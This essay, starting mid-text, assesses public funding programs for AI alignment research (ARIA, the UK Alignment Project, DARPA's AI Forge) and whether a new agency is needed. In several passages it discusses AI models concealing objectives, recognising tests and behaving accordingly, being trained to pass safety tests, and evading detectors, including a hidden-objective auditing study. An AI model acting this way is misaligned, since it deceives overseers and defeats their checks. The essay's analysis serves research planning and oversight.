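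ARIA published its reasons for each change, which ARPA-E did not do when it rewrote its teams' milestones. The results so far are mostly preparation. One team, for example, interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of how supplies move. Ammann wants convincing demonstrations on important systems by the end of 2027, but she doesn't say how many or how large. The program has also moved somewhat away from alignment, since it now focuses more on checking AI systems' outputs than on making the systems pursue the right aims.

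### The Alignment Project's sixty grants

The Alignment Project is the most direct of the three. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try to.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Outside experts and a board then chose 60, about one in thirteen of the original applications, to receive an average of £450,000 each. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* set a deadline of September 10, 2025, and ministers announced the awards a little over five months later, compared with nearly nine months for ARPA-H's surgery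 awards.

The funded projects vary widely. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how designers could shape an AI system's behavior by deciding what it remembers. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that should make the outcome easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The grants are too recent to have produced much, but the money is significant for such a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that the largest charitable funder spent only about $12 million on this kind of research in 2024.

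The field's small size also creates conflicts of interest that Norton Zinder's committee would have recognized. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, as a member of the project's advisory board. Nothing suggests that he had any part in choosing LawZero, and a board without leading researchers would be worse informed, but neither announcement explains how the project handled the conflict. OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic also have an interest in what the grantees find, because the research could show that their products are unsafe.

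In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* has since told applicants that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who hired students in the hope of a second grant would have had a few months' warning.

### AI Forge

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA program on AI interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping it within limits its operators set), and adversarial robustness (making it hard to trick). CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the administration was worried about using unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security work.

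DARPA responded with AI Forge. In January 2026 it brought eight leading AI companies together with officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies to agree on a set of problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists the problems. One is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after an AI agent has taken many steps. Another is to build models that recognize when a task is beyond their ability and ask a person for help. The list sets no numerical targets or dates for the interpretability problems, unlike ARPA-H's call for better surgical scanners.

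The selection process also differs from the one DARPA is known for. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains that each university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle. A council of government agencies chooses which teams may present their ideas and which of those receive funding. Each project ends after 12 months with a demonstration to the council, and the published steps include no midterm test. New calls for proposals are expected about every six months. In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) suggested awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but awards in the first cycle were limited to $1.5 million, not counting computing.

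Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's first inquiry, but no project was active in late August 2026. In late October, fifteen months after the Action Plan, DARPA's *AI Forge* still referred to the forum that will manage the research in the future tense. DARPA's separate CLARA program combines machine learning with logical reasoning so that people can verify the results (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*).

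### Who wants a new agency

Few people have published a detailed proposal for a separate alignment agency. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, came close in a 2023 Politico article that called for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" to bring the leading companies together and build secure government data centers. Sol Spiegelman's objection to comparing cancer research with the moon landing also applies to alignment, because nobody has a good theory of how an AI model acquires its aims.

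Most other proposals give the work to existing bodies. The think tank IAPS welcomed the Action Plan's DARPA program, and IAPS researcher Joe O'Brien asked for more work on subjects that companies neglect, such as how AI systems interact with each other. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which published the fuller plan for HARPA, has proposed research agreements between the government and AI companies but not an ARPA for alignment.

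Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress want more preparation for AI systems that automate AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, has a rule against creating any new regulatory apparatus that someone could easily misuse. A research agency could satisfy that rule because it need not regulate anybody, but the paper doesn't propose one.

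### No death rate to bring down

A president can promise to halve the cancer death rate because doctors record cancer deaths regardless of how the research is going. Alignment has no comparable measure, since the failures that matter most may not have happened yet, and a model that conceals its aims will produce no failures to count until it acts on them.

An agency could measure progress by counting known AI incidents, but the total would rise as more people used AI and as investigators got better at noticing problems. It could also count how many models pass a safety test, but developers can train a model until it passes. If the model has only learned what the test looks for, the pass rate improves without making anyone safer. Cancer survival statistics can mislead in a similar way, but cancer researchers can use the death rate instead, while alignment researchers have no comparable measure.

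### Companies own what researchers need to study

A cancer researcher can get tumor samples from hospitals all over the country, but the most capable AI models belong to a handful of companies, which decide who may examine them and how closely. Models whose full files are public are very useful for university research, but they may not show problems that appear only in the most advanced systems.

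The kind of access a public agency's researchers have to a model matters as much as whether they have access at all. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but an agency whose researchers can only send a model questions should not expect to learn what researchers with fuller access could.

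Governments have begun to negotiate access to unreleased AI models. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that the three companies agreed in 2026 to let CAISI test models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards so it could look for dangers. These agreements cover the government's own testers but don't automatically extend to academics with grants.

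### Models that change faster than programs

ARIA's canceled competition suggests that alignment programs can go out of date before they begin. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. If capability doubles every *d* months, a program lasting *t* months ends with models 2^(*t*/*d*) times as capable as those it started with:

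| Period | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI Forge project | 12 | 3 times | 5 times |
| First phase of ARPA-H's surgery program | 24 | 11 times | 28 times |
| Safeguarded AI, start to finish | 42 | 64 times | 340 times |
| ARPA-H's whole surgery program | 60 | 380 times | 4,100 times |

These figures are rough. Researchers usually measure this kind of growth by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and a model that can work for 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as hard to align. The trend could also slow down. Even so, human tumors in 2029 will be much like those of 2024, so a surgical scanner that takes five years to build will still be usable, whereas AI models may have a different design by the time a method for reading their internals works.

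AI systems could also speed up programs by doing some of the research. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of biology software, work that would have taken a human engineer two to seventeen weeks. Much alignment research consists of similar programming, so a one-year project could now attempt work that once needed a larger team or more time.

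But rebuilding software is unusually easy to check, because the result can be compared with the original. Someone who asks an AI system whether a second AI system has a hidden objective may have no way of checking the answer. One of the problems DARPA lists for AI Forge is how people can evaluate research by systems that know more than they do. It suggests using AI models as judges and testing whether those judges are reliable. The AI doing the research could also share the fault it is looking for. Ammann's program avoids some of this risk by having a small, trusted piece of software check every proof, though people still have to decide what to prove. One of her open questions is whether leading models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

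Automation therefore solves only part of the timing problem. It makes experiments cheaper, but it also gives researchers more results to check and improves the models they are studying. As commercial models got better, ARIA's project to improve AI's abilities became pointless, but its tools for checking AI's work became more valuable. A public agency should prefer projects like the checking tools, because companies will pay to improve AI's abilities anyway.

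### A hidden objective and the Heilmeier questions

Suppose a program manager wants to detect a hidden objective deliberately trained into a test model. She would have to answer the same questions as a candidate at ARPA-H. The cost below assumes five teams, each funded at AI Forge's first-cycle limit.

| Question | Her answer | Can she answer it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Tell whether a model has an aim that it conceals, and what the aim is | Yes |
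| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They question the model, search its training data and study its internal activity; without inside access they may fail | Yes |
| What is new, and why will it work? | Teams will change a suspected cause inside the model and see whether its behavior changes as predicted | **Partly.** Nobody knows whether this will work on much larger models |
| Who will care? | AI developers, and governments that buy AI | **Partly.** No buyer has promised to use it |
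| What are the risks? | The model may recognize the test, or the method may find only planted objectives | **Partly.** She can name them but not say how likely they are |
| How much, and how long? | $7.5 million for the first year, plus computing | **Partly.** She doesn't know the cost of computing or how many years the work will take |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Midterm: find planted objectives. Final: find objectives that nobody planted | **Midterm only** |

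The midterm exam is quite easy to write. Another group could prepare a set of models, plant objectives in some of them, and ask each team to find at least 90 percent of the objectives without too many false alarms. The test needs many models, because with only 20 planted objectives, a method that finds 80 percent on average would pass about one time in five. With 100, it would pass fewer than one time in 150. An AI lab can train more test models fairly cheaply, whereas the surgery program needs a real operation for every test.

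The plan breaks down at the final exam because researchers have no known answer to check against if they didn't plant the objective. If the method finds no hidden objective, the model may not have one, or the method may have missed it. Planted objectives may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident during training, just as a tumor implanted in a mouse can be easier to treat than one in a person. DARPA also warns that capable agents can learn that they are being tested and behave accordingly.

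The problem therefore only partly meets the conditions for an ARPA-style program. A manager could run the midterm as a program with firm milestones, but the final exam would first require research on how accidental objectives form, which nobody can schedule.

### What to promise and what to call failure

A promise to "solve alignment" by 2035 would combine the rash deadline of the 1971 campaign with the vague target of the 2016 panel. Nobody agrees on what a solution would look like. An agency could safely promise to publish an annual score for how well the best methods find faults planted in the newest models it can get. It would keep that promise even if the score fell because models had improved faster than the methods, and the public would learn something important from the drop.

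A team that shows its detector can't catch a model trained to evade it has produced a useful result, and if the agency punished such results, teams would soon report only successes. A team has failed if it can't run the test it promised, or if it keeps adjusting the test until the detector passes. The agency should end projects for those reasons and publish each project's original target alongside its decision. ARPA-H's public directory doesn't do this.

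The alignment agency should also be free to spend nothing. Under the open call in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA reviews proposals every quarter and may fund none of them. This rule makes sense for a field with few experienced researchers, because a manager who has to use up a budget will eventually fund weak work. Congress would have to accept slow spending, which can easily look like failure, as ARPA-H's unspent balance shows.

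### Grants, managed programs and the people to run them

The cancer cases suggest which problems suit grants and which suit managed programs, though they don't support an exact split between the two. Better containment for AI agents suits a managed program, because other teams can attack each design and count how often it fails. Work on how models acquire aims is more like the study of dormant cancer cells, and a deadline at month 24 would encourage researchers to choose experiments they already expect to work. More of alignment seems to resemble the second problem, so a new agency should probably begin with most of its money in long, flexible grants and move toward managed programs as good tests appear.

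The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a smaller institute fund that falls in between. It pays up to £200,000 a project in monthly installments, each dependent on a report of progress against milestones. These terms protect public money, but they seem too strict for someone pursuing an uncertain idea, and the Howard Hughes terms would suit that person better.

Hiring will be harder than at ARPA-H, which has had trouble finding managers. Leading AI companies can pay several times ARPA-H's salaries and offer shares. The AI Security Institute has nevertheless recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offers them computing power and early access to leading models, which a university can't match. An agency without those resources would probably have to hire people the companies didn't want.

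Staff will also leave for the companies they used to assess. Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI when it was the US AI Safety Institute, now works at Anthropic. Her move was not improper, but a manager on a three-year term who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it. Banning such moves would deter good candidates, but the agency should at least make managers sell their shares in AI companies and keep them out of decisions about recent or likely employers.

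AI Forge also allows only American citizens and permanent residents to lead its projects, and foreign researchers need approval to join the later stages of a bid. These restrictions are understandable in a defense program, but a civilian agency could draw on many more people, as the Alignment Project did when it funded researchers in eight countries.

### Getting access, and getting results into use

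The NCI Formulary, which gives researchers access to cancer drugs on terms agreed with each company in advance, is a good example for an alignment agency to follow. The agency could make similar agreements with AI companies. Approved researchers would then study the companies' models on secure computers, under standard rules on secrecy and publication.

The agency should choose the studies itself, whereas the Formulary lets companies refuse them. Companies could ask for time to fix a dangerous flaw before publication, but they should not be able to block publication. If companies don't agree to this voluntarily, Congress could require access by law, or the government could make it a condition of buying their products.

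AI Forge promises universities access to the most advanced models and computing. In its first cycle it will supply both through the cloud, and applicants have to estimate in their proposals how much they will need. DARPA sets no fixed limit on computing per project. GovSignals doesn't say whether researchers will be able to examine the internals of the companies' models, which interpretability research would often require.

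The same companies are the main users of the results, since nobody else can change how they train their models. A cheap method that makes a product more reliable will probably spread without help. AI Forge asks for open-source licenses so that anyone can adopt its methods. A test that might delay a release is less likely to spread on its own, because a company that uses it could fall behind rivals that don't.

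Alignment has an advantage over medicine here, because ARPA-H has no buyer for its inventions, while governments buy a great deal of AI and can require certain tests. FAS wants federal agencies to favor interpretable systems for high-stakes uses. The Pentagon, which agreed with seven companies in 2026 to put their models on classified networks, could do this in its own contracts. But it may not share all of alignment researchers' goals. A defense buyer will pay for an AI system that obeys its operators but may be less interested in one that refuses some of their orders. Reuters notes that Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, was not among the seven companies.

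### Money that outlasts a government

AI Forge rests on a presidential plan, and the Alignment Project lost its promised second round without any change of government. A law that provides several years of funding would protect an American agency better, as such a law protected the first Moonshot. It should let a new president choose new subjects but not cancel existing projects that are meeting their targets.

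The Alignment Project is also protected by its many funders, which include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities and companies. If one leaves, the rest can carry on. But AI companies are the funders most able to fill a gap, and a program that came to depend on their money could hardly claim to be independent. An agency could limit company money to a fixed share of its budget and bar it from any project that tests the donor's own models.

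### The case against a new agency

A new agency would start slowly in a field that moves fast. ARPA-H announced its surgery awards 29 months after it received its first money. AI capabilities would double four times in that period, by Fist and colleagues' figure for software. The AI Security Institute already has staff, computing power and access to models, and it could award more grants within months if the government funded them. DARPA and the National Science Foundation also know how to run competitions. This is a strong argument against creating a new agency, though AI Forge's slow start shows that an established one can also lose a year.

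AI companies could argue that they are better placed than any agency to do this research, because they have the models, the computers and many of the best researchers, and can try a new method on the next model they train. A public program can't match that, and it would waste money if it repeated work that companies do well. But companies have less reason than a public program to publish a result that would embarrass them or to study a danger that won't affect sales. DARPA argues that some research is hard for either a company or a university to do alone, because it needs both a company's scale and the deep, mission-driven work found elsewhere. OpenAI appears to agree at least in part. Mia Glaese, one of its research executives, said when the company joined the Alignment Project that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions".

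Some alignment research may also make AI more capable. Dalrymple expects companies to use ARIA's open-source tools to train models that reason better, and he thinks this is good for everyone because better models will make the tools more useful. People who think AI is already advancing too quickly will disagree. An agency can't avoid the problem entirely, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product. For each proposal, the agency can assess whether the work would help people check AI systems more than it would help companies build stronger ones, and publish its assessment.

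For the next few years, the case for expanding existing programs is better than the case for a new agency. The United States could give CAISI or the National Science Foundation a separate alignment budget, set in law for five years or more, with a director who can hire outside the usual rules and make grants and milestone-based awards. The parent body might absorb the program, as happened to HSARPA. If that began to happen, or if companies refused to give the program's researchers proper access, Congress would have a good reason to create an independent agency, which would get a head start from the program's staff and test models.
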